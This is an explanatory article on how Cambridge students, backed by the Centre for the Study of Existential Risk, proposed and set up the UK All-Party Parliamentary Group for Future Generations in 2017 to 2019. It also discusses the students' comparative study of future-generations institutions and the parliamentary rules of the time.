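# How Cambridge students founded the UK All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, 2017 to 2019

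## The parliamentary group and the Cambridge centre behind it

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, joined Parliament's official register of such groups in October 2017. Its purpose was to promote the interests of people not yet born. Three Cambridge students proposed the group in a research paper after comparing how other countries represent future generations. It launched publicly in Parliament on 22 January 2018. Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, and the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) hosted them at first.

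CSER's notice of the launch says the group was created in October 2017, but some sources date it to January 2018 because they count from the launch, about three months later. Hanton (2018), an eyewitness report of the launch titled *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations*, treats that event as the beginning. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD), which worked on how democracies deal with long-term problems, was inconsistent. Its *New APPG for Cross-Party Dialogue on Future Generations* (2017) announced the group as brand new in December, a month before the launch, while its *All parties for tomorrow* (2018), published the following April, dated the group from January.

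### What an all-party parliamentary group is

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and peers from several parties who share an interest in a subject or a country. APPGs have "no official status within Parliament", according to UK Parliament's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups*, and are run by MPs and peers, often with outside help. In 2017 there were about 600, on subjects ranging from breast cancer to Zimbabwe, and it was ordinary for an MP with a cause to form one. w4mp's *Guide to All Party Parliamentary Groups* (2007), written for MPs' staff, recommended an APPG as a way to spread awareness of an issue inside Parliament and to help launch events and publicity.

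The powers of an APPG are easy to overestimate, partly because its activities resemble those of a select committee, an official committee of Parliament. An APPG can hold meetings, invite ministers and outside experts to speak, run an inquiry, publish a report and win other members over to a cause, but it cannot make law. A select committee can summon witnesses and request documents, and the government has to respond to its reports, whereas an APPG can only ask people to come, and ministers are free to ignore what it publishes. King's College London's *All Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs) and researchers*, a guide for academics, says that the rigour of APPG reports varies considerably between groups. Lancaster University's *Work with All-Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs)* warns that the "inquiries" some groups launch carry less weight than official ones.

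Still, a group with no powers can have influence. In 2018 the APPG on British Muslims published a report on the definition of Islamophobia that used the work of Abdoolkarim Vakil, a lecturer at King's College London, and contributed to the most widely adopted definition in the country. A year later a report by the APPG on Youth Affairs prompted a Commons debate, during which the government announced new bursaries for students of youth work. King's took both cases from its own submissions to a national research assessment, in which universities put forward their best examples of influence. They show what an APPG can achieve when things go well, but are probably a poor guide to what a typical one achieves.

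MPs rarely have time to organise meetings and gather evidence for an APPG, so an outside body often supplies the secretariat, which handles meetings and paperwork. The British Dyslexia Association does this for the APPG on dyslexia, and the charity Crisis does it for the one on homelessness. Paul Thomas found in a 2015 study that corporations gave APPGs the most money and benefits, though charities supported more of the groups. As King's College London points out, such help keeps members informed but also creates an opportunity for lobbying, and a group's policy aims are likely to match those of the organisation behind it. Understanding the purpose of the Future Generations group therefore requires looking at CSER as well as the MPs.

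### Existential risk and short-termism

CSER studies existential risk, a term that overlaps in ordinary use with global catastrophic risk. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill about a tenth of humanity or do comparable damage, though the threshold varies. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a later CSER submission to a House of Lords committee, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues note that some works set it at a tenth of the human population and others at ten million deaths. A tenth of the world's population in 2017 was about 750 million people, roughly 75 times the second figure. Avin and colleagues write that the Black Death would qualify by either measure.

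An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the end of human civilisation. The stricter academic definition, which Avin and colleagues take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a desirable future. Because the loss must be permanent, a collapse from which people rebuilt after five centuries would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Human history therefore contains no past cases to learn from, and any response has to come before the event.

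Short-termism is the tendency of governments to favour present concerns over long-term ones. FDSD's *Giving Tomorrow's Citizens A Voice Today* (2017) traces it to short political and budgetary cycles, to departments that pursue separate targets, and to the fact that only people alive today can vote. Even sensible and caring politicians can be short-termist for these reasons. If a minister spends money on a danger that may arrive in forty years, the minister bears the cost now and someone else gets the benefit.

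The two ideas are connected because rare disasters seem unlikely within one term of office. Suppose, as an invented example, that a catastrophe has a one per cent chance of happening in any five-year parliament. A government could reasonably expect to get through its term without it, but over a century the chance is about 18 per cent. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's account of CSER's influence, makes the moral argument that a disaster on the scale of the Black Death would be terrible for the people who lived through it, but one that derailed civilisation would also harm later generations, who have no voice or vote. CSER made the same connection when it announced the group's first meeting, saying it expected the APPG to improve discussion of future generations, "and hence existential risk".

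That "hence" is open to dispute, because a group for future generations need not focus on existential risk. Somebody could care a great deal about future generations but think mainly of pensions, housing or soil, and regard human extinction as too remote for a parliamentary group to spend time on. This group leaned towards existential risk because of its Cambridge origins.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

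Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012. Price was the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, Rees was the Astronomer Royal and a member of the House of Lords, and Tallinn was a software engineer who had co-founded Skype. Price and Tallinn met by chance. Tallinn told Price that, when he felt pessimistic, he rated an accident with AI as a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease. Price was struck to hear this from someone with so much practical experience in the industry, and he introduced Tallinn to Rees, who had already written a book on catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century* (2003).

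Artificial intelligence was among the centre's subjects from the start and was, in a sense, why its founders came together. The University of Cambridge set out their argument when it announced the project. It began with a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in which a sufficiently intelligent machine would design better machines, which would design still better ones. Price and Tallinn argued that such a machine was possible because brains are made of ordinary matter and fit inside a skull, so the complexity that thought requires must be finite. Computing power was doubling every two years, and they considered it irresponsible to assume that it would stop short of that level. The critical point might come when computers could write programs as well as people do. Price compared the human position after that to that of gorillas, which are dying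 out because humans control their surroundings, not because humans are particularly hostile to them.

Neither man offered this as a forecast. Price said that nobody could predict such a thing with certainty, and argued that the uncertainty was a reason for research. He admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction. He thought that if the risks were real, this reputation made them worse by keeping serious people away, and that a Cambridge centre could make the topic more respectable.

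CSER existed mostly on paper for its first few years. In April 2015, *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) described it as a network of worried people with no physical home and a research programme still in preparation. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived that September. CSER's *About us* lists the areas they and their successors worked on as biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. AI received a large share of the attention. In 2015 CSER helped to organise a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter, with thousands of signatures, supporting research into safe and beneficial AI. In 2016 it launched a sister institution, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million over ten years.

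The centre had also begun to talk to policymakers. In September 2015 it held an event on the policy implications of AI with the London think tank Policy Exchange. The following spring, it and three other organisations, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, submitted joint written evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which was looking into robotics and AI. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists the joint submission for the hearing of 24 May.

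Two further submissions date from 2017. On 29 June the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. Its *Call for evidence* (2017) asked for responses of no more than six sides of A4 by 6 September. Simon Beard, a CSER researcher who worked on evaluating extreme technological risks, wrote the centre's reply with help from several colleagues. Beard's *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) opened with the benefits of AI and argued that the committee should care about who received them as well as how large they were. It then raised the possibility that future advances might pose a catastrophic risk. The last part dealt with regulation and acknowledged that government intervention could make the problem worse as well as better. The document is more cautious than the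 2012 announcement might lead readers to expect.

The other submission went to the Science and Technology Committee. CSER mentioned it in the notice of the group's first meeting, without naming the inquiry, and presented the APPG as the next step after this evidence and its meetings with civil servants. Unlike a select committee, an APPG had no powers, but it had the advantage that its members could return to the same subject for as long as they wanted. Select committees pick their own subjects, and the Lords committee on AI had to report by the end of March 2018.

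### The student society

The three students did their research through the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, a student society that CSER had helped create in 2016. (Sentience is the capacity to feel or experience things.) Beth Barnes, a computer science student, founded it, and CSER describes its focus as improving the long-run future. Few records of the society survive, and *Future of Sentience Cambridge*, a page in the University of Cambridge's listing of talks, shows only one event, "Humanity's Greatest Threats - and How You Can Help Tackle Them", on 14 October 2016 in the Webb Library at Jesus College. The four speakers included Rees and Catherine Rhodes, a CSER researcher, so the society had access to the centre's senior people from its first months.

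Natalie Jones, a doctoral student who led the research project, came to it from climate work rather than AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Natalie Jones*, a short profile in her own words, she says her involvement began in 2013 with climate change, first as a youth activist and then in policy work. The project on future generations came later, at Cambridge, and through it she became an affiliate of CSER.

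Cambridge's own accounts differ on how much of the founding belongs to the students and how much to the centre. CSER wrote at the launch that students had created the group, and in its *Six Month Report* it claimed only to have supported them. The University of Cambridge later stated that CSER researchers had created the group with MPs and peers, on the basis of a paper that CSER researchers had supervised. The university made that claim in a submission to the national research assessment, where it needed to show that its staff's research had changed something outside academia, so the earlier accounts deserve more trust on this point. CSER was probably closest to the truth in a notice from the summer of 2018, where it wrote that Cambridge students had established the group, working with CSER researchers.

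### A wider debate about a voice for the future

Others in Britain were asking the same question. On 11 April 2017, six months before the group was registered, FDSD and two academic centres held an event on whether the United Kingdom should have a commissioner for future generations, an official who would defend the interests of people not yet born. Peter Davies described the existing office in Wales, and Sándor Fülöp described the one in Hungary. Both insisted that the public had to see such an office as legitimate. Some participants also wanted it to have binding legal powers, so that a minister could not ignore or abolish it.

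Victor Anderson, of the Centre for the Understanding of Sustainable Prosperity, responded with three ways to fit something similar into the British system. The government could set up an advisory office, Parliament could create a committee to advise on legislation, or the courts could protect the interests of future generations, for instance by requiring the Supreme Court to interpret laws consistently with them. Several participants liked the committee best, preferably in the House of Lords, which they thought better at taking the long view. Others found a committee far too modest and asked for a full ministry, or even a third house of Parliament.

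FDSD wrote in July, after the snap general election, that lobbying for legislation would probably be futile for the next few years because Brexit would take up Parliament's time. Some participants saw an opportunity in Brexit, since the bill that would carry EU law into British law might have room for a clause on future generations.

Anderson's list did not include an APPG. An APPG would have been a poor substitute for any of the bodies on the list, but it needed only enough willing members of both Houses, not a bill, a minister's consent or a court ruling. It also did not rule out the larger schemes. FDSD reported that by April 2018 the new group had informally backed the foundation's proposal for a House of Lords committee for future generations.

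## The students' study of institutions for future generations

Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018) proposed the APPG in *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*. The three students presented the paper at CSER's 2016 conference on catastrophic risk, and the journal *Futures* published it in February 2018, when the group had existed for four months. In a note in the reprint (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024), which appears in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, they say they helped create the group. The paper is therefore best read as the case for a plan that they went on to carry out.

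Earlier research on representing future generations had mostly dealt with environmental problems such as climate change and species loss. Jones and her co-authors wanted to extend it to catastrophic risks from technology and work out what would suit the United Kingdom, particularly England.

### Premises and measures of success

The first of the argument's two premises is that governments neglect future generations partly because of short-termism. Global risks add to the problem because the benefits of reducing them are spread across the world. No single country has much reason to pay, so the students expected countries to provide too little protection.

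The second premise is that society considers the rights and interests of future generations important. Jones and colleagues assumed this without trying to prove it. They acknowledged a well-known philosophical difficulty. Present decisions affect who will be born and how well they will live, so it is hard to say that a bad policy harms people who would not otherwise have existed. They replied only that several theories of justice between generations could support the premise anyway.

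The students judged institutions by three measures: their effect on present decisions, whether they got politicians and the public talking about future generations, and how long they lasted. They admitted that the first measure was vague, because the institutions' powers differed so much that any narrow definition of impact would unfairly exclude some of them. They included longevity because institutions of this kind tend to face a challenge to their existence within a few years, usually within one election cycle.

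### The six institutions

The table lists the six cases roughly from the weakest to the strongest, with the dates and powers that Jones and colleagues gave.

| Country | Institution | Dates | Position | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | Futures Forum | 2005– | Company at arm's length from parliament | Research, advice, education |
| Singapore | Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009– | Prime Minister's Office | Research, advice, education |
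| Finland | Committee for the Future | 1993– | Standing committee of parliament | Research, advice, education |
| Wales | Future Generations Commissioner | 2016– | Independent of government | Advice, "binding" recommendations |
| Hungary | Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | Independent of government | Investigation, legal enforcement |
| Israel | Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Organ of parliament | Proposing and "vetoing" legislation |

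Finland's parliamentary committee came closest to what the students wanted. It has 17 members of parliament, from all parties in proportion to their seats. Every four years it writes parliament's response to a government report on the country's future, and it otherwise chooses its own subjects. It has little formal power over legislation, but the government had tended to adopt its responses. The students attributed its survival to cross-party support from the start, a national tradition of futures research, and having enough power to matter without provoking a serious challenge. They also thought that having politicians as members gave the committee's findings more weight.

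According to Anderson (2018), in *Protecting the interests of future generations*, the committee became permanent only in 2000, after successive governments had resisted the change. In its early years, it had three staff and no role in scrutinising legislation, and ambitious MPs often thought it was not worth their time.

Singapore's centre trains civil servants to plan for several possible futures and to notice early signs of large changes. Jones and her co-authors liked this method because it could take account of unlikely disasters. They doubted that such a centre would work as well in Britain, since one party had governed Singapore for half a century and could plan decades ahead with little fear of losing office. In 2004, as Anderson recounts, the Scottish Parliament considered a committee like Finland's and decided against it. Scotland's Futures Forum grew out of that discussion and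 organised more than 100 events between 2011 and 2016, but Jones and her co-authors found it hard to tell whether these had affected policy.

Jones and her co-authors used Israel's Commission for Future Generations as their main example of an institution with too much power. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed the law creating it in March 2001, and the former judge Shlomo Shoham became its first and only commissioner. He could comment on bills in twelve policy areas and propose bills of his own. Jones and her co-authors also credited him with an "effective veto", but the law did not contain one. The Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016) printed a translation of the law in a paper that the World Future Council later put online. The law required committee chairs to invite the commissioner to debates and to allow him reasonable time, at his own discretion, to prepare an opinion.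 He could therefore delay a bill by taking long enough, which mattered most for budget measures with a deadline.

According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), Shoham rarely used this power, and only behind the scenes, because he expected delays to antagonise everyone. It could still be useful as a threat. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) describes how he used it informally against government representatives to speed up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools.

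Nobody replaced Shoham when his term ended in 2006, and by 2010 the post no longer formally existed. Members of the Knesset complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. One objected that it had gone beyond supplying facts and begun to decide what was morally good. The commission had at most four staff and a budget of about €400,000 a year, so interference was probably the more important complaint.

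Hungary's commissioner had to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Sándor Fülöp, who took the post in 2008, had about 35 staff, most of them lawyers. They investigated complaints from citizens, and Fülöp could suspend environmentally harmful administrative measures while their legality was under review. Jones and colleagues wrote that the office handled over 200 substantive cases a year, many of them successfully. Then the Fidesz party won power and wrote a new constitution, which merged Hungary's four parliamentary commissioners into one office. Fülöp's post lost its independence and much of its budget, and he resigned in 2012.

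According to the paper, Fülöp's interventions against business and government had probably created pressure to weaken him. This is plausible, but the other three commissioners, who dealt with different subjects, also lost their separate offices. The government was using its two-thirds majority to rewrite the constitution, and a milder commissioner for future generations might have fared no better.

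The Welsh commissioner's office was too new for the students to judge. The first commissioner had taken office in February 2016, under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, to monitor how 44 public bodies met targets for sustainable development and well-being. The paper overstates the commissioner's powers when it calls the recommendations binding. Rose and Hoffmann explain that a public body can refuse a recommendation if it has a good reason, or take a different course, as long as it replies and gives its reasons.

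### The Sustainable Development Commission

Britain had already lost a related institution, the Sustainable Development Commission, which advised the UK government, examined departments' plans and often disagreed with official policy. Much of its work affected future generations, though they were not its explicit subject. It had no statutory independence, so the government easily abolished it after the 2010 election. Jones and her co-authors were unsure of the motive but suspected that the commission's criticism had contributed.

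The closure unexpectedly strengthened the case for the 2015 Act by persuading Welsh politicians that an administrative body without legislation behind it was fragile. Peter Davies, who had been the commission's member for Wales, became an interim commissioner there and helped advance the legislation.

### The dilemma and the seven recommendations

Jones and colleagues concluded from the examples of Israel and Hungary that politicians reject institutions that receive too much power too early. But they also believed that protecting future generations would take very large changes, which a weak institution could not bring about. This left them with a dilemma, because an institution strong enough to make those changes would probably not last.

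The British constitution made the problem worse. Parliament can repeal any statute, so no law could guarantee the future of a British commissioner in the way that a constitution can elsewhere. The authors decided that a UK institution should begin without substantive powers, and they made seven recommendations:

1. Parliamentarians should form an APPG on future generations.
2. The government should have to describe the long-term risks of every bill in its explanatory notes.
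3. Research institutes and think tanks, including CSER, should form an expert panel to advise the government.
4. If Parliament passes a British Bill of Rights, it should include the rights of future generations.
5. In the longer term, Parliament should create a formal committee on future generations.
6. Any institution for future generations should have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology as well as environmental sustainability.
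7. Civil society should build strong cross-party support for these measures.

The APPG came first because it was the easiest to set up. The students wrote that it needed only ten interested parliamentarians, while a formal committee needed Parliament to act through its standing orders. An APPG could also build the cross-party support that they thought had helped Finland's committee to survive. Members who disagreed with their party's line could use it to bring the subject into party discussions, and it would give charities and campaign groups a way into Parliament. The students suggested CSER or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as the outside supporter, and compared this to the Finnish committee's relationship with a research centre at Turku University.

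They hoped the APPG would eventually lead to the formal committee. The paper's opening summary and Jones and colleagues' summary on CSER's website both call this a "Select Committee", but the full recommendation is for a joint committee, with members from both the Commons and the Lords. The model was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which checks government bills for compatibility with human rights. The new committee would check every government bill against the rights and interests of future generations and investigate whether departments took them into account. It would have had a much larger role in legislation than Finland's committee had.

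The recommendation on technology reflects the paper's origins in existential risk research. The students listed synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and AI as developments that could bring catastrophic risks, and argued that governments understood these dangers less well than older ones such as nuclear war. They wrote that only the Israeli institution had a mandate covering technological risks. The notes to the Israeli law did mention possible harm from genetic engineering, but by the students' own account, Finland's committee also had to cover the effects of technological development on society. Anderson writes that technology received more of the Finnish committee's official attention than sustainability did. The six institutions mostly lacked a mandate for existential risk specifically. The recommendation applied to any new body, including the APPG.

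### The options they rejected

The most radical proposal that Jones and colleagues considered was the philosopher Rupert Read's plan for a third house of Parliament, made up of "Guardians" chosen from the public by lottery, as jurors are. The Guardians could veto new laws that threatened the basic needs of future people and force a review of existing ones. Jones and colleagues rejected the plan because institutions with vetoes had not lasted, and also had doubts about selection by lot.

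The students also rejected an annual day of debate in the House of Commons. It might bring publicity, but they feared that a token event would make politicians complacent and undermine work during the rest of the year.

A Royal Commission, an advisory body that the government appoints to investigate a particular issue, seemed too temporary to the students. Most take two to four years to report. The students mentioned one exception, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which worked for 40 years and had considerable influence. None of the six institutions in their study has lasted that long, so they perhaps dismissed this option too quickly.

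### How well the cases support the argument

Six cases are a small basis for a general rule, and Jones and her co-authors did not explain why they chose these six over others. Only Israel and Hungary clearly fit the claim that strong institutions do not last. The countries also differ in many ways besides the strength of their institutions. The authors discussed some of these differences, especially for Singapore and Wales, but could not separate their effects from those of institutional design. Anderson asks whether Finland's committee did well because Finnish politics is unusually unpolarised. Finnish parties are used to governing in coalitions, and their committees normally meet in private. If that is why the committee did well, a similar one might not do nearly as well at Westminster.

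Another difficulty is that the students used survival as one of their measures of success. An institution that avoids conflict scores well on longevity even if it changes very little, so the comparison favours weak institutions. Israel's commission lasted only five years but launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded, by Rose and Hoffmann's count. It might have done more for future generations than a weaker body would in twenty years. The students had no way to compare the two, because they never said how much influence an institution should give up to last longer.

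A later comparison only partly supports the dilemma. In *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, Rose (2024) examined eight independent offices for future generations. He counted an office as strong if it had a basis in primary law and at least one power that politicians could not simply ignore. Governments had dismantled two of the three strong offices (those in Israel and Hungary), but also two of the five weak ones (Britain's Sustainable Development Commission and a French council that lasted from 1993 to 1995).

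Rose also scored each office's formal powers out of 21. Among the offices that did not survive, the original Hungarian one scored 19, the Israeli one 15 and the French council 6. The Welsh office, with 12, and the reduced Hungarian office, with 13, both survived. Rose concluded that an office is most likely to survive when it is neither too strong nor too weak. This is tentative because there were only eight cases, and particularly because one of the survivors, the reduced Hungarian office, is what remained of an office counted as a failure. But the British and French examples show that weak offices can fail too.

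Rose also found that Israel and Hungary had created their strong offices when growth was slow and unemployment was high. Countries could therefore set up a strong institution even in poor circumstances, but keeping it was harder. Jones and her co-authors treated creating an institution and keeping it as a single question of political realism.

None of the eight offices Rose studied was a group of serving politicians, so his results do not transfer directly to an APPG. An APPG has no legal powers for a government to resent and no public office for a government to close. Its weakness is that it depends on its members staying interested and on somebody outside Parliament doing the work.

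Jones and colleagues knew that their proposals might be too small, but argued that a small step is better than none and could provide a foundation for more radical change. This is reasonable if the small step does not replace a larger one. But they had rejected an annual debate because a token gesture could breed complacency, and someone could raise the same objection to an APPG. The best reply is probably that an APPG can work throughout the year and press for a formal committee, though this only holds if it does so.

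### The institutions in 2026

The Finnish committee is still active and has published *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), an AI-assisted study of 100 technologies that could change society. Hungary's office still exists in its reduced form, as a deputy to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights.

The post of Welsh commissioner has now existed for ten years. Derek Walker, the second person to hold it, opened a review of energy policy in July 2026. *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (Business News Wales, 2026) describes the power to hold such a review as his strongest. In November he asked for a pause in approvals of new AI data centres until Wales had national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). He told the BBC that he had been "frustrated at progress" (*Wales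 facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*). He has also asked the Welsh parliament to set up a Committee for the Future, with Finland's as one of the models.

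## The inaugural meeting and registration in October 2017

Jones and her co-authors had put an APPG first among their recommendations because it was easy to set up, and the rules in force in 2017 did make it easy. Anyone could suggest such a group, and a handful of MPs and peers could create it by meeting in one room. The fullest account of the inaugural meeting is the report on CSER's website.

### The rules in 2017

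The rules come from the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015). The Commissioner maintains the Register of APPGs and can investigate groups that break the rules. A slightly revised version of the guide, dated May 2017, applied in the parliament elected that June.

A new group began with an inaugural meeting, where it elected its officers. The meeting had to take place at Parliament on a day when both Houses were sitting, normally with at least a week's notice. At least five members of either House had to attend, including at least one MP. The group needed at least four officers, all MPs or peers. At least two, including the chair, had to be MPs, and at least one officer had to come from the government side and one from the main opposition party. After the election, the group had 28 days to make its entry in the Register.

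The notice of the meeting had to list any speakers from outside Parliament and appear in the All-Party Notices, a bulletin that the whips published on Thursdays, though sometimes not during a recess. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Registration Form for All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2017) advised groups that they might have to contact the whips a few weeks before the meeting.

In return, a registered group could use the words "All-Party" and "parliamentary" in its name and had priority over unregistered groups when booking rooms at Westminster. These privileges were small but useful to students who wanted to hold events there.

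Jones and her co-authors wrote that an APPG needed "a mere 10 interested Parliamentarians". The guide's rules on members and officers do not include that figure or any minimum membership. A group needed five people at a meeting and four willing officers. The mistake made an APPG sound harder to form than it was, though ten may have been a practical estimate, since a group with exactly five supporters could not hold a formal meeting if one of them was busy.

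### The first officers

The meeting elected Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, as chair and Bambos Charalambous, also a Labour MP, as vice chair. The other two officers were Cheryl Gillan, a Conservative MP, and Lord Rees, a non-party crossbencher in the House of Lords. The Conservatives were in government and Labour was the main opposition party.

| Requirement | Minimum in 2017 | The group's first officers |
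|---|---|---|
| Officers in total | 4 | 4 |
| MPs | 2, including the chair | 3, including the chair |
| Government side | 1 | 1 (Gillan) |
| Main opposition party | 1 | 2 (Zeichner and Charalambous) |

The group had four officers, the minimum required, and the minimum number from the government side. Its officers included one more MP and one more opposition member than required. If any officer had left, the group would have had 28 sitting days to elect a replacement. Gillan would have been the hardest to replace because her successor would have had to be another Conservative.

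Rees was the best known of the four and the closest to the project, but the rules required the chair to be an MP, so as a peer he could be co-chair at most.

The choice of officers fell short of the strong cross-party support that Jones and her co-authors had recommended. One officer was a Conservative, and none came from the Liberal Democrats or the Scottish National Party. But officers are only part of a group's membership, and the rules required every APPG to be open to all members of both Houses.

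### The speeches

Rees told the meeting that most children born now would be alive in the 22nd century, and that politicians should not ignore their interests or those of the other people who would live then. A child born in October 2017 will be 83 when that century begins in January 2101, so in a rich country the claim requires little optimism about lifespans. It also avoids part of the philosophical difficulty that the students had acknowledged in their paper, because present decisions do not determine whether children who are already alive will exist, although they do affect who else will live in the 22nd century.

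Rees added that people's horizons were growing while political decisions were becoming more short-term. He suggested that even medieval governments seemed to have planned better for the long term. Many past generations had been optimistic about the future, he said, but his own increasingly had to be pessimistic about the prospects it was creating for its descendants. CSER gave no examples to support the medieval comparison, so it is difficult to assess.

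SJ Beard, who had written CSER's evidence to the Lords committee on AI, spoke next about the difficulty of regulating new technologies such as AI. Their potential may not become clear for many years, but people are in a strong position to influence their development now. Regulators therefore have to either act before they have good evidence or risk others making the important choices first.

Beard answered that developers were already having a productive debate about how to make such technologies as beneficial and as safe as possible, and that regulators and other policymakers needed help to learn from it. This gave the APPG a plausible role, since it could bring developers and policymakers together without writing any rules. But developers have a stake in how governments regulate them, so a group that relied on their debate would also need to hear from people outside the industry.

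Julius Weitzdörfer, a CSER researcher who worked on responsible research and innovation, described three challenges in thinking about future generations: the tragedies of the commons, the horizon and the uncommon. CSER did not define them in its report, but it listed three areas in which it was working on them, and these seem to match. They were environmental regulation, horizon scanning (the search for early signs of future problems) and disaster planning. The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource that nobody has enough reason to protect. The tragedy of the horizon presumably concerns harm that falls beyond the period decision-makers care about, and the tragedy of the uncommon seems to be the neglect of disasters so rare that few people have experienced them.

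These three speakers all belonged to CSER. The centre's report includes nothing that Zeichner, Charalambous or Gillan said, so it is better evidence of why Cambridge researchers wanted the group than of why the MPs agreed to lead it.

The report also outlined provisional plans to host public events and convene parliamentary debates on subjects such as environmental change and technological development. The group hoped to work with other APPGs as well. An APPG has no official status, so "convene" presumably meant either holding its own discussions or having members request a debate in the usual way.

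### The entry in the Register

The parliamentary record confirms the group's existence but adds little about its founding. UK Parliament's *Register Of All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2018) lists Future Generations as a subject group in its edition of 18 July 2018. It also lists groups on artificial intelligence, climate change, the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" and limits to growth, so the group had several possible partners.

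A full register entry had to give the date of the inaugural election, the officers and their parties, and a statement of purpose of up to 50 words, and to declare outside benefits worth more than £1,500. For this group's founding, these details come from the people involved. CSER and the APPG for Future Generations' *Aims*, on the group's own website, both date it to October 2017, but neither gives a day. The full list of officers comes from CSER, although FDSD also named Zeichner as chair that December. CSER and the students themselves are the sources for how the students' research led to the group. There is no particular reason to doubt any of this, and anyone at Westminster could easily have corrected a false claim about who held office.

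The month is slightly ambiguous because "created" or "established" could refer to either the election of officers or the registration, and the rules allowed up to four weeks between them. After the general election, the Commissioner's office asked for forms by 15 September and expected to publish the first Register of the new parliament in early October. If the group held its inaugural meeting in October, it missed that edition and would have appeared in a later one, with new editions coming out about every six weeks.

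The registered purpose may have been an aim that FDSD quoted, which was to make Parliament pay more attention to future generations and to look for ways to "institutionalise representation" of them. This would fit easily within the 50 words allowed for a purpose, but FDSD did not say where the wording came from.

The entry may not have mentioned CSER as the secretariat. In 2017, a group had to declare an outside body's secretarial work only if it cost that body more than £1,500 a year. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards told groups to estimate this cost from staff hours and pay. If, for example, a centre paid an assistant £15 an hour, the assistant could work 100 hours a year, or about two hours a week, without the group having to declare it. CSER had said it would provide the secretariat, but Cambridge students did much of the work, and unpaid students would have added little to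 the centre's costs.

Minutes of the inaugural meeting would show who attended. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards required groups to record attendance and decisions at formal meetings and to keep the minutes for at least five years. The group therefore had to keep the minutes of an autumn 2017 meeting only until autumn 2022.

### Who founded the group

Formally, only parliamentarians could found an APPG, and at least five had to attend the inaugural meeting. Outsiders could join as external members, and a group could charge them a subscription, but they could not vote or hold office. As chair, Zeichner was responsible for ensuring that the group and its secretariat followed the rules, and he had to sign a declaration to that effect on the registration form.

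The students initiated the group. They had proposed an APPG in their study, and in a Huffington Post article quoted on CSER's website, they wrote that they had "mobilized academics, industry leaders, MPs and Peers" to form one. The new group's coordinators, Natalie Jones and Tildy Stokes, both gave Cambridge email addresses as contacts. CSER's report of the meeting included a photograph of the group's "team", seven people of whom only Rees was a parliamentarian. None of these accounts credits an MP or a peer with the idea.

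CSER's contribution is harder to measure. The group's *Aims* page says that CSER supported its establishment, while its later *About the Secretariat* page says that CSER "played a key role". The stronger wording is defensible because the centre had helped to create the student society, supplied the speakers and promised a secretariat, and its co-founder Rees was one of the four officers. But the University of Cambridge's later statement that CSER researchers created the group gives the students too little credit, since CSER supported the project rather than started it.

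The students can reasonably be said to have founded the group, with CSER's help, while MPs and peers formally constituted it. The group needed their consent, but they had given the same consent to about 600 other groups. Proposing a group on this subject and then doing the work of setting it up was much less common.

CSER wrote of the meeting that, as far as it knew, this was the first time such a group had been founded by parliamentarians "rather than by governments or civil society". That claim looks odd, because Finland's Committee for the Future is a clear counterexample if "such a group" means any body of parliamentarians concerned with the long-term future. The committee consisted of members of parliament, dated from 1993 and became permanent in 2000, although successive governments had resisted this. The students had described it in the study that led to the APPG.

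The claim is compatible with the Finnish example if it is read more narrowly. Finland's committee is an official part of its parliament, so the APPG may have been the first informal group of parliamentarians devoted specifically to future generations. But the contrast with civil society is then misleading, because students and a university research centre had organised the group.

### Later rules and current registration

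Forming an APPG is harder now. The All-Party Parliamentary Health Group's *Registration Form for All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2024), a completed copy of the official form issued in July 2024, sets out the newer requirements. A group must have at least 20 members from the two Houses and exactly four officers, and no MP may be an officer of more than six groups. A foreign government may not provide or fund the secretariat. Groups must also name the organisation that acts as their secretariat even if its work is worth less than £1,500, so cheap or voluntary help is no longer exempt.

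The Future Generations group could not have registered under these rules with the 18 MPs and peers, including Zeichner, who supported it at its launch. It also ran on a very different scale from some established groups, such as the Health Group, whose secretariat donated staff time valued on the group's form at more than £72,000 a year.

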